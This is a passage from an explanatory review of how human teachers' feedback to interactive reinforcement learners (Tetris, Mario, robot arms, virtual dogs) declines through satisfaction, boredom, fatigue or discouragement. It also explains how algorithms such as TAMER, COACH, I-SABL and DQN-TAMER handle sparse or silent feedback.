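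People also respond to a learner's record when they talk freely. In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2009), people spoke to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. What they said, and how they said it, varied with the robot's past performance. These teachers had no script, which makes it less likely that the effect in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment came from the slider or the "bad dog" label.

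### What robot errors do to teaching

If teachers do less because the learner is performing well, they should do more when it makes a mistake. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four, it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip a cup of tomatoes or spilled onion outside the bowl.

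Each video lasted about 20 seconds. One group of 32 people could rate what they saw as good or bad, or tell the arm to make a particular movement, such as opening its gripper. Another group of 30 typed whatever they liked. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback referred to.

The researchers varied the order of the videos, so the errors were not concentrated at the beginning or end of the session. In an ordinary training session, by contrast, the learner makes fewer mistakes as the teacher gets more tired. If people treat errors differently in this study, fatigue is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

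People treated the videos with errors differently, though not always by spending more time on them. Those who had to choose between ratings and instructions did spend longer on these videos. The Bayes factor was 11.7, which means the data were about 12 times as likely if errors affected teaching time as if they did not. For those who typed freely, it was 0.203, which means the data were about five times as likely if errors had no effect on teaching time.

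The first group's extra time may reflect the type of feedback more than people's willingness to teach. People in that group usually gave successful videos a simple rating and responded to errors with instructions, which meant choosing from seven options instead of two. The second group wrote longer comments about errors but did not take longer overall. Both groups marked shorter sections of the video when something had gone wrong, as if to show the robot exactly where the problem was.

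Some of the free comments suggest why success did not save time. One person thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes, although the result would still work. Another wanted it to pour into the centre of the bowl. When one teacher thinks a learner has learned the task, another can still see plenty of faults, particularly if the teacher can describe small faults.

These results support the idea that people adapt their teaching to the quality of what they see. They do not show that people stop giving feedback when the robot succeeds, because Huang and colleagues required at least one piece of feedback on every video. The videos also showed a robot that never improved, so no one could become satisfied with its progress.

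An experiment by Chi and Malle (2023), which Huang and colleagues cite, addresses the question more directly. People taught social norms to artificial agents and gave instruction less often as the agents made fewer inappropriate responses, which is what we would expect if teachers stop when they are satisfied. But if the agents improved over the course of a session, their teachers had also been working for longer, so the decline could reflect both the agents' improvement and the time spent teaching.

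### Teachers and critics

Knox and colleagues tested the satisfaction explanation more directly in the first of their Tetris experiments. Their main prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would settle for a reasonably good learner and then "dramatically" reduce their feedback. People who thought they were commenting on a recording would not have this reason to stop, because they would believe their feedback couldn't improve the learner. If this second group gave more feedback and produced better learners, researchers might have to mislead people to get the best teaching from them.

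Some of the researchers had the opposite hunch, that teachers would care more about the outcome than critics would, and would therefore give more feedback and get better results.

Neither prediction came true. Teachers and critics gave feedback about equally often, and their learners ended up playing about equally well. (The critics' feedback did in fact train their learners.) The Bayes factors in favour of no difference were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance. Starting from even odds, these raise the probability of no difference to about 82 and 81 percent.

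This is evidence against one version of the satisfaction explanation, in which people give less feedback because they consider their job done. If that were a strong influence, the teachers' feedback should have declined more than the critics', but it did not, at least over 720 time steps.

The comparison between teachers and critics is much weaker evidence against diminishing returns. The critics knew that the recording was supposed to show a learner in training, and they saw it improve just as the teachers did. A critic who has watched 50 tidy placements may find the next one as unremarkable as a teacher would. Both groups could also have become bored at the same rate. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed some people to watch a learner that did not improve.

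The strict wording of the instructions also made it hard for satisfied teachers to behave differently. The looser wording in the second experiment would have made this easier, but everyone in that experiment was a teacher, so there were no critics to compare them with. Knox and colleagues had dropped the comparison after the null result and turned to learners that were made to misbehave.

The Bayes factor for frequency applies only to average frequency across the session. Two groups can have the same average even if one starts high and falls while the other stays level. Knox and colleagues found no sign of such a difference, but they did not calculate how strongly the data favoured equal rates of change.

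### Do praise and criticism fade alike?

Counting key presses makes criticism appear to fade whenever the learner improves. Suppose a learner makes 50 bad placements in its first 100 and 10 in its next 100, and the teacher punishes every one. Punishments fall by 80 percent, but the teacher is as strict as before. A fair comparison uses the share of good actions that the teacher praises and the share of bad actions that the teacher criticizes.

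According to the advantage function, as the learner improves, praise for each good action should shrink and criticism for each bad action should grow. Total praise and total criticism over a session should still balance. The learner in the earlier example takes the good action with probability p and earns 1 − p for it, and takes the bad action with probability 1 − p and loses p for it. Both totals are therefore proportional to p(1 − p), however good the learner is.

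Real teachers give more praise than the formula implies. In both experiments by Knox and colleagues, every group gave more praise than criticism per time step, measured by the strength of the feedback. The museum feedback was closer to balanced, with 52 percent of key presses approving. The participants who were still praising a dog after seven perfect days also departed from the formula, under which a learner that never makes a mistake should earn no praise.

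Teachers seem to be lenient about lapses too. According to the formula, a mistake should annoy people most when it comes from a learner that usually gets things right. But when the good dog suddenly took a detour, it received an average of −10.8, compared with −18.3 for the dog that had never done any better. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that people punish a good learner more harshly. Isbell and colleagues thought Cobot's satisfied users were similarly forgiving.

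If this leniency is common, a TAMER learner that has become good at its task will get little positive or negative feedback, because its teacher no longer thinks correct actions deserve comment and doesn't consider rare mistakes worth correcting. A teacher who followed the advantage function exactly would still report the mistakes.

### Silence as a teaching decision

Most of these experiments required a response to every action, so they could not show people choosing to say nothing. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) instead asked people how they would help the cleaning and medication robots learn better. The 34 participants answered in their own words after each of six clips, giving 204 answers. The same people had estimated the robots' progress in the 2025 study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

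Some participants proposed doing nothing because the robot appeared to have mastered the task, which Hilpert and colleagues call "satisfied supervision". One wrote, "I think the robot has it all". Others wanted to leave the robot alone so that it could explore, or to avoid disturbing it once it had started to find the best route. The researchers regard these as teaching decisions, because the person is still watching and has a reason not to intervene.

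The answers also help explain the mixed results with the virtual dogs. People judged the robots against both each robot's earlier behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and the demands of the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). A teacher who uses both standards could praise a clumsy learner for improving, lose patience with one that has stalled, and still praise one that has performed perfectly for some time.

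Participants said what they would do, in answer to a question that assumed the robot needed help. They had no key to press to give feedback, so they could not get tired of pressing it. The study therefore cannot show how much of the missing feedback in a real session is due to teachers being satisfied with what the robot has learned.

The distinction matters when a person supervises a robot and steps in only to correct it. Fewer corrections are then the aim, but a falling count does not prove that the robot is learning. One of the participants who would have left the robot to itself gave this reason: "I have reached the end of my wisdom". A log of key presses would not distinguish that teacher from the one who thought the robot had learned it all.

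## Do boredom, effort and task difficulty drive teachers away?

Some teachers give less feedback because the robot is doing well and needs no more teaching. Others may do so because they are bored or tired, or because nothing they do seems to help. Researchers often call all of this fatigue, but the causes are different.

Boredom comes from having too little to do, as when a Tetris learner places 50 pieces well in a row and its teacher has nothing to correct. Fatigue comes from too much effort for too long, and a tired teacher may still be interested. Discouragement comes from effort that gets no results, such as repeatedly punishing a mistake that the learner keeps making. A rest should help a tired teacher and a more varied task should help a bored one, but neither will do much to help someone who thinks the learner can't be taught.

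### Who has measured tiredness or boredom?

In the best-known studies of declining feedback, researchers assume that people get tired. Li and colleagues write that people "may get tired of giving explicit feedback", such as pressing keys, and give this as a reason for trying to learn from facial expressions. But they don't report measuring tiredness or boredom in their museum visitors. MacGlashan and colleagues designed their dog experiment to work around fatigue rather than measure it.

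Newer studies often measure how demanding teaching is, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) used a version of it to compare teaching a robot by moving its arm, by joystick and by gesture. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, added nine questions about specific burdens, such as working out what the robot still needed to learn.

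None of the six standard ratings covers boredom. A teacher with almost nothing to do would report low demand and effort, and so would one who was comfortable and absorbed. The frustration rating is closer to a measure of discouragement, but frustration has other causes too. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), people supervised several robots while playing a memory game, and some of their frustration came from a system that repeatedly interrupted the game to ask for help in very similar situations.

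Researchers can also ask people directly how tired they are. The questionnaire in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes "How tired did you get as trials went on?" In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), people working with robots reported no significant fatigue after the experiment, even though their median workload ratings ranged from 40 to 71, depending on how the system behaved. Demanding work does not always leave people feeling tired, at least when they are working with a robot rather than teaching it.

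Discouragement cannot explain every decline. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) measured the share of people who went on to teach more after each round of positive feedback about their teaching. In one group the share fell from 54 percent after the first round to 29 percent after the fifth, and in the other from 47 to 27 percent. These people had good reason to think their teaching worked. They may have been satisfied, bored or tired, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

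### When teaching turns into keeping watch

Psychologists have studied boredom and fatigue much more closely in people who monitor screens than in people who teach robots. Findings from monitoring tasks can suggest why teachers give less feedback over time, but cannot confirm it.

Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals. Their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years.

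Researchers disagree largely over whether fatigue or boredom makes performance decline over time. According to overload theories, watching closely uses up a limited supply of mental resources. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites a supporting experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to remember locations. According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that people can do worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and that they report more wandering thoughts as time passes.

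Asking teachers how they feel may not reveal whether boredom or effort drives them away. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that people describe even monotonous watching as effortful, tiring and stressful. A bored teacher might therefore sincerely report being tired.

Once a robot plays well, a teacher who no longer comments on routine good moves can end up waiting for a rare lapse, much like someone watching Mackworth's display. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) discusses a similar change among drone supervisors as automation moves them from active control to monitoring.

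Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied such supervisors in four-hour sessions in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The simulated vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As the session went on, people generally reacted faster to events the system generated but became less able to keep their attention on the task. If robot teachers behave the same way, they don't notice some of the mistakes they seem to forgive.

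People can also keep responding after they have stopped thinking about their answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and the upward trend was clear for two of the three people. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", although a different mix of texts in the later batches could also lengthen the runs. The same measure would be unreliable in robot teaching, because a robot that has learned to perform well should receive long runs of approval.

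People can also choose to pay less attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI tools said that how carefully they checked the output depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One person became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

### Is it easier to recommend an action than to judge one?

If judging is dull or tiring, another way of teaching might hold people's interest for longer. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues tested this in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks between two hills to build up speed. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning.

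Ten of the students judged the car's last action. Approval added 1 to the learner's ordinary reward and disapproval subtracted 1. The other ten recommended accelerating left or right, and the car did so at once. Students in both groups could also choose not to respond. They had half a second to respond at each step, and could lengthen or shorten that time by 25 percent.

The researchers made the learner slow so that the person's input would matter more. They also explained the solution in advance, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving until it stops, then turn around. Each student trained the car for one episode, and the session ended when the student thought the car had learned or got tired of giving advice.

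| Measure | Recommenders compared with judges | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Accuracy of advice | Almost twice as high | Below 0.001 |
| How well the car seemed to follow advice | Rated higher | 0.115 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146 because they had so few participants, which is exactly the p-value of the last result in the table. By the usual standard, recommenders gave more advice and more accurate advice, but the differences in how often they gave it and how well the car seemed to follow it could easily be due to chance.

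Bignold and colleagues also conclude that recommenders were willing to help for longer. The total number of steps equals the number with advice divided by the share with advice, so if the number more than doubled and the share almost doubled, the total can have been only slightly higher. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that recommenders mostly gave advice more often rather than staying much longer.

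The sessions also contained very little advice. Across both groups, people gave advice on 9.15 steps on average, which implies about six or fewer for the judges and at least twelve for the recommenders. Twelve consecutive steps would take about six seconds. An experiment on this scale can show which kind of advice people give more readily, but not which kind they would still give after 15 minutes.

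Delay probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so a recommendation to go right is still correct if it arrives one step late. A late judgement is applied to the car's next action, which may be the opposite of the one the teacher meant to judge. To handle delay, TAMER spreads each key press over several recent steps, but this learner applied each press only to the current step. Consistent with this explanation, recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

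A bias towards approval may have lowered the judges' accuracy further. They approved 66 percent of the time on average, and none approved less than 57 percent of the time. The car could accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate, so an untrained car choosing at random would be right only about a third of the time. Many of the judges' approvals would therefore be wrong unless they mostly commented on good actions, which Bignold and colleagues think people tend to do.

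The recommenders may have given more advice because it took less effort or because it was more interesting. Judging is normally easier because it does not require knowing the solution, but here everyone already knew the solution. A recommender only had to notice which way the car was moving and press the matching key. A judge also had to see which action the car had chosen and compare it with the right one within about half a second. The judges' poor accuracy suggests they found it hard to keep up.

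Interest could still have played a part. Recommenders could steer the car and see it respond, while judges were training a deliberately slow learner and may have seen little effect. Most people in both groups were happy with how long they had spent, with no significant difference between the groups. The questionnaire had no questions about boredom or effort, and Bignold and colleagues do not report how many people stopped because the car had learned or because they were tired. There is slightly more evidence for effort than for interest. A version in which the car stored recommendations and acted on them only in its next attempt would help separate the two, because recommending would take the same effort but no longer bring an immediate reward.

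People do not necessarily teach more when teaching is more pleasant. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), people found one learner less frustrating, more responsive and more intelligent than another, but the amount of input they gave the two did not differ significantly. The preferred learner also needed less training time, so people may have given it input at a higher rate.

### What happens when the task gets harder?

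Harder tasks give teachers more to correct, which should prevent boredom, but they also make teachers wait longer for results. Suay and Chernova (2011) studied this in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, where a small humanoid robot called Nao learned to sort objects into two cups. They varied the size of the state space, the set of situations the robot can tell apart.

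In the small version, the robot recorded only whether an object was plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version, it recorded four visual measurements, which gave 6,480. The robot could then treat two plain objects of different colours as different kinds of object, and had to learn separately what to do with each. In half of the experiments, the teacher could also guide the robot by pointing out a part of the scene, which narrowed its choice of next action.

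| Teaching method | Small state space | Large state space |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 18 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Feedback and guidance | 14 minutes | 31 minutes |

Each time is an average of three trials. With feedback alone, training took about three times as long when there were 18 times as many states. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports the same pattern in a similar comparison. With its basic method, the robot needed up to 36 minutes in the small state space and had not fully learned after an hour in the large one. When teachers could also give instructions, it needed at most 17 minutes in the small space and 24 minutes in the large one.

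Teaching a physical robot can be both boring and discouraging. In Suay and Chernova's test with a large state space and guidance, each action took almost ten seconds, so the teacher spent most of the half-hour waiting.

However, their experiment does not show how people react to this. The only teacher was one of the researchers, who followed a fixed rule. The researcher gave feedback on each of the robot's first 20 actions, and after that only on mistakes and the five actions following each one. This rule made feedback rarer as the robot improved.

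Less experienced teachers had more trouble. When 31 people later spent ten minutes each teaching a Nao to clear toy insects off a table with the same kind of learning, many saw no improvement until the end. Some stopped giving rewards, and others changed how they gave them in the hope of a better response. All 31 stayed the full ten minutes, although they were free to leave. The changes in feedback look like discouragement, but there is no count of how many people stopped giving rewards.

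People are presumably discouraged by a lack of visible progress, which may have little to do with how much the robot is learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 robot-teaching papers. In some of these experiments the robot could not learn from its teacher at all, but its scripted movements and glances made it look as if it were learning. People kept exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing to help it. A robot that learns without showing it could lose its teacher even though the teaching is beginning to work.

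### Teachers whose learners never got good

In one analysis of their second Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues counted only teachers whose learners consistently cleared more than 10 rows per game. They also dropped the first two blocks of training, when many learners had not yet reached that level. With these restrictions, feedback was generally more frequent.

Frequent feedback may make learners better. A TAMER learner learns nothing from silence, so a teacher who rarely presses a key may never get it past the beginner stage. Poor performance could also discourage feedback, since someone whose learner keeps losing after 200 pieces may decide that pressing keys is pointless. Or a third factor could affect both feedback and performance, such as how well the teacher understands Tetris or how much they want to be there.

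Two of these causes could reinforce each other. A poor learner may discourage its teacher, who then gives less feedback, so the learner stays poor. This loop might help explain why so few learners ended up between very bad and very good. The gap could also come from Tetris itself, since placing pieces slightly better can make a game last much longer.

Removing three discouraged teachers could change the average amount of feedback considerably. Suppose the 19 baseline teachers gave feedback on 50 percent of time steps on average, and the three whom Knox and colleagues removed gave it on only 10 percent. The other 16 would then average 57.5 percent, although nobody had changed their behaviour. The people whom Knox and colleagues had already excluded for stopping early or hardly responding may have been the most discouraged.

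The order of events would help separate the explanations. If feedback usually drops before the learner falls behind, the lack of feedback is more likely to be causing the poor performance. If the learner falls behind while its teacher is still pressing keys, and the teacher then gives up, discouragement is the more likely reason for stopping. Knox and colleagues collected data that could show the order, but they report only group averages.

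### Teachers who made the task harder

Mario earns most of his points by running to the right and finishing the level, which Li and colleagues found easy to teach. They observed that once Mario had learned this, some of the museum visitors began to teach him more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. To do this, Mario had to unlearn running to the right, and he sometimes stopped or went left. Average scores rose quickly, then fell, then partly recovered.

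These teachers may have been bored with running, or they may have had their own idea of what a good Mario player does. Either way, they did not consider their teaching finished once the score was high. If a teacher no longer cares about the score, a falling score does not reliably show that the teaching failed.

The change of goal may not explain the whole fall. When Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with random approval and disapproval in place of the visitors' feedback, scores again rose and then fell. Random feedback has no goal, so part of the pattern may come from the situations Mario encountered in those sessions. Li and colleagues did not count how many visitors changed goals or compare their feedback with everyone else's, so we don't know whether a new goal kept people teaching. Feedback fell across the museum groups even though some people had found a new goal.

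People may stop teaching sooner when a task is very easy, because they have nothing left to do, or very hard, because they see no results from their effort. But none of these experiments compared several difficulty levels of the same task while letting people stop when they wanted.

### Separating boredom from perceived progress

Boredom and satisfaction can both grow during an ordinary session, but an experiment could separate them by showing people the same actions in a different order.

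Suppose teachers watch 200 short clips of a robot tidying a room and believe that their feedback is training it. The robot does well in 140 clips and makes a mistake in 60. Half of the teachers see most of the mistakes early, so the robot seems to improve from about 50 to 90 percent correct. The other half see the same clips shuffled, so it seems stuck at about 70 percent. Within each half, some teachers see the same room throughout and others see a new room every few clips. All of the teachers can respond or stay silent, and they can leave at any time without losing pay.

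Everyone then sees the same 20 final clips, four of which contain mistakes. By this point all the teachers have watched for the same time and seen equal numbers of good and bad actions. Half of each group also gets a five-minute rest just before these clips. The likely results depend on why people go quiet:

| Main reason for silence | Who gives the least feedback on the final clips? | What happens to the four mistakes? |
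|---|---|---|
| Boredom | People who saw the same room throughout | Teachers often miss them |
| Satisfaction | People whose robot seemed to improve | Teachers still punish them |
| Discouragement | People whose robot seemed stuck | Teachers see them but let them pass |
| Fatigue | People who had no rest | Teachers often miss them |

Teachers may have more than one reason at once for giving less feedback, and a rest might relieve boredom as well as fatigue. The researchers should therefore also vary how demanding the task is, for instance by asking some teachers to remember which objects the robot has already moved. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that vigilance researchers test their own theories this way. If feedback falls faster with the extra demands, fatigue is a better explanation than boredom, and a slower fall would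 favor boredom.

After the final clips, people would rate their boredom, their tiredness and the robot's progress, and say which mistakes they had noticed. Anyone who left early would answer the same questions before going, because otherwise the results would leave out the most bored and discouraged teachers.

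## What does a learner lose when feedback becomes rare?

When a teacher stops pressing keys, for whatever reason, the learner receives no signal, and its program needs a rule for handling the silence. It can skip the time step, record a score of zero, or treat the silence as a hint about whether the action was right. How much a decline in feedback harms learning depends largely on which rule the programmer chose.

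### Silence as a score of zero

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a score of zero for missing feedback is ambiguous. Zero lies halfway between approval (+1) and disapproval (−1). It is better than −1, so the learner has a reason to keep the action, but it is also worse than +1, which is a reason to try something else.

Suppose a learner values a good action at 1, because the teacher has always approved of it, and a rival action at 0.6. Its learning rate is 0.2, so after each time step it moves the value of the action it just took a fifth of the way towards the latest score. The teacher is now content and stops pressing keys, so every score is zero.

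| Silences so far | Value of the good action | Value of the rival | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Good action |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Good action |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Good action |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Rival |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.48 | Good action |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | Rival |

After the teacher stays silent three times, the learner abandons a behaviour that the teacher was content with. If the teacher is still watching, they have to punish a mistake that the scoring rule caused. If the teacher has left, the learner alternates between the two actions while the values of both fall towards zero.

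A long record of approval only delays this. If the learner instead averages all its scores, ten approvals followed by seven silences give an average of 10/17, or 0.59, which is again below the rival's.

TAMER avoids the problem by suspending learning until the next key press, so the good action would keep its value of 1 however many times the trainer stayed silent. But a learner that ignores silence also can't correct its mistakes until the trainer gives feedback again.

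Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, tested the two rules with real teachers. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. For each rat, the dog had to run to the correct one of four edges. Learners that ignored silence got all 12 points right in 17 percent of sessions, and learners that scored it as zero did so in 19 percent.

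The rules probably performed alike because only one edge was correct. The three wrong edges would rarely have had a positive value, and an approved action whose value decays towards zero still ranks above actions valued at zero or below. Scoring silence as zero is riskier when several actions are partly good, as in Tetris.

### Silence as a message

Many dog trainers give a treat for the right response and nothing for the wrong one, so their silence means "no". A teacher who only scolds is silent when things go well. A learner that knows which kind of teacher it has can learn even from time steps when it gets no feedback.

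In the model by Loftin and colleagues, the teacher first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The teacher then stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seemed right, and μ− after one that seemed wrong. The chance of silence is therefore:

- after a right action, (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after a wrong action, εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

For example, a learner might have four possible actions, each with a 25 percent chance of being right, and a teacher who misjudges 5 percent of actions. The learner tries one action, and the teacher gives no feedback.

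| Teacher's habit | μ+ | μ− | Chance that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on almost everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

For comparison, explicit approval would raise the chance to 86 percent with any of these teachers.

In practice the learner has to work out the teacher's habits during training. Loftin and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called I-SABL (inferring strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which works as follows:

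1. It starts with a guess at the right action in each situation.
2. It goes through the whole session so far and estimates how often the teacher was silent after actions that match the guess, and after actions that do not.
3. It gives each action a score of α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × silences, and makes the action with the highest score its new guess. The weight β is positive if this teacher's silence tends to follow right actions and negative if it tends to follow wrong ones.
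4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

One silence from the teacher in the table who mostly praises would count against an action about 60 percent as much as an explicit disapproval.

This helped with real teachers. In a second study with volunteers, I-SABL learned all 12 positions in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that ignored silence. But the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, whose members tend to withhold praise rather than punish. Across the two volunteer studies, teachers mostly praised in 125 of 227 sessions and mostly criticised in six. Among paid online workers, about 86 percent of the sessions that Loftin and colleagues analysed had frequent feedback of both kinds, which leaves less to gain from interpreting silence.

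In simulations, a learner that interprets silence correctly may need little feedback. On a grid with 192 possible target behaviours, I-SABL identified the one that a mostly critical teacher wanted after an average of 76 steps and 15 explicit signals. The version that ignored silence needed 191 steps and 37 signals. A learner that assumed the teacher mostly gave praise, and so took silence for disapproval, failed in most runs. The simulated teachers followed exactly the model that I-SABL assumed, which real people will not do.

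The bigger problem when a teacher's feedback declines is that the model assumes the teacher's habits are fixed. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring errors, then rewarded only some correct responses as the dog improved. A learner that had concluded from the early minutes that silence means "wrong" would interpret the later silences as criticism, even as the teacher grew more satisfied. With the numbers above, 17 silences would cancel ten approvals if the learner never revised its view of the teacher. I-SABL does revise its view, but slowly, because it gives old time steps as much weight as new ones.

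Such changes were uncommon in these short sessions. In the first volunteer study, about 85 percent of sessions stayed in the same category from the first half to the second, and only three of 144 moved from frequent praise to mostly criticism.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested fixed interpretations of silence instead. They asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in videos of Pac-Man, and the volunteers stayed silent on 30 percent of moves. The researchers then gave these judgements to learners that also learned from the game's score. Learners did best when they took silence to mean "good", even when the researchers had told the volunteers that silence meant Pac-Man could have done better.

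This does not show that people meant "good". The moves in the videos came from the researchers' own play and were better than random, so marking every move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad. The same can happen with any competent learner. Suppose a learner is right 90 percent of the time, and its teacher is silent after 30 percent of right actions and 50 percent of wrong ones. Silence is then weak evidence of a mistake, but 84 percent of silences follow right actions.

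Telling teachers how the learner will interpret silence did not help either. With open-ended instructions, the learner averaged 462 and 413 on two game boards using the volunteers' judgements. When the researchers told volunteers that silence would mean "no mistake", the averages were 447 and 371. Without a teacher they were 426 and 354, so on the second board this instruction removed most of the benefit of having a teacher.

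### Praise that fades before it stops

If a TAMER learner skips silent time steps, silence doesn't lower its value estimates, but weaker praise still can. In the earlier example, the good action has a value of 1 and its rival 0.6. If the teacher still approves but now gives only 0.2 each time, the same learning rate lowers the good action's value to 0.84, 0.71, 0.61 and then 0.53, so the learner switches to the rival after the fourth reward.

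MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a TurtleBot robot trained with TAMER. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so the feedback TAMER predicted for staying still fell below what it predicted for driving forward. One of the researchers did the teaching, and they designed the scenario to expose this flaw, so the result shows that TAMER can unlearn this way but not how often it does so with ordinary teachers.

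Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and the basic update after each action is:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here f is the feedback, α is the step size, and π(s,a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. The ∇ term is the direction to change θ to make this action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Faint praise still moves it in the positive direction, but by less, and silence makes f zero, so the policy doesn't change.

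A simple learner chooses between two actions with equal probability and has a step size of 1. Praise of 0.5 for the good action raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent. Further praise of 0.38, the action's new advantage, raises it to 69 percent. If the teacher then stops giving feedback, the probability stays there.

COACH samples actions according to their probabilities, so without more feedback this learner would keep making the wrong choice 31 percent of the time. TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so it would be right every time if its predictions ranked the two actions correctly. Gradually reducing praise does not harm a COACH learner, but the learner stays unreliable if the teacher stops too soon.

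COACH can also learn more from each key press by keeping a fading record of recent decisions, called an eligibility trace, and adjusting all of them with each press. On the TurtleBot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, the trace for the ordinary buttons lost half its strength in about 0.4 seconds. The trace for a special strong-reward button took nearly four minutes. A teacher who presses rarely can therefore reward a long stretch of good behaviour at once, but the press also rewards any mistakes in that stretch.

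### Saving the experiments for when someone is watching

A learner can plan around a teacher's limited attention. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that can already put cups away but is looking for a faster method. If it experiments while nobody is there to stop it, it may cover the kitchen floor in broken glass.

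For each situation, their algorithm lists the actions that the teacher has seen and the actions that have received more approval than disapproval. It then chooses as follows:

1. If a person is watching, it tries an action they have not yet seen half of the time, and otherwise picks an approved one.
2. If nobody is watching, it picks only from the approved actions.
3. If the list it needs is empty, it chooses among all its actions by combining past feedback with what it has learned from the task's own rewards.

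Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested this on a robot pushing a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. In simulation, a program acted as the teacher and gave feedback on 90 percent of actions while "attentive". When it was attentive for 20 of 100 attempts, the learner's total reward over training was 44 percent higher than with a standard method that ignores attention. The gain fell to 26 percent when the teacher was attentive half the time, and to 6 percent when it was always attentive.

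The test with real people was too small to confirm this. The researchers dropped four of the 14 participants because of errors by the robot or the person, and each of the other ten taught one of the two learners. They watched ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, watched four more and then left the robot alone for one. The new method did slightly better over these 20 attempts (p = 0.79). The difference was larger when the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation (p = 0.085).

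The researchers also told the robot when people were watching. A real robot would have to detect this itself, and it could easily mistake a bored teacher who is still facing it for one who is watching. The third rule is also weak, because a robot left alone in an unfamiliar situation has no approved actions and goes back to experimenting.

### A teacher who never comes back

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, prepare for a teacher who leaves for good by combining human feedback with the reward built into the task. Their learner makes two predictions for each action. H is the feedback the teacher would give, and Q is the total task reward that would follow. It picks the action with the highest value of:

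α_q × Q(s,a) + α_h × H(s,a)

The two weights start equal, but α_h shrinks by 0.01 percent at every step, so the teacher's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. The teacher guides early exploration, and the task reward gradually becomes the main influence.

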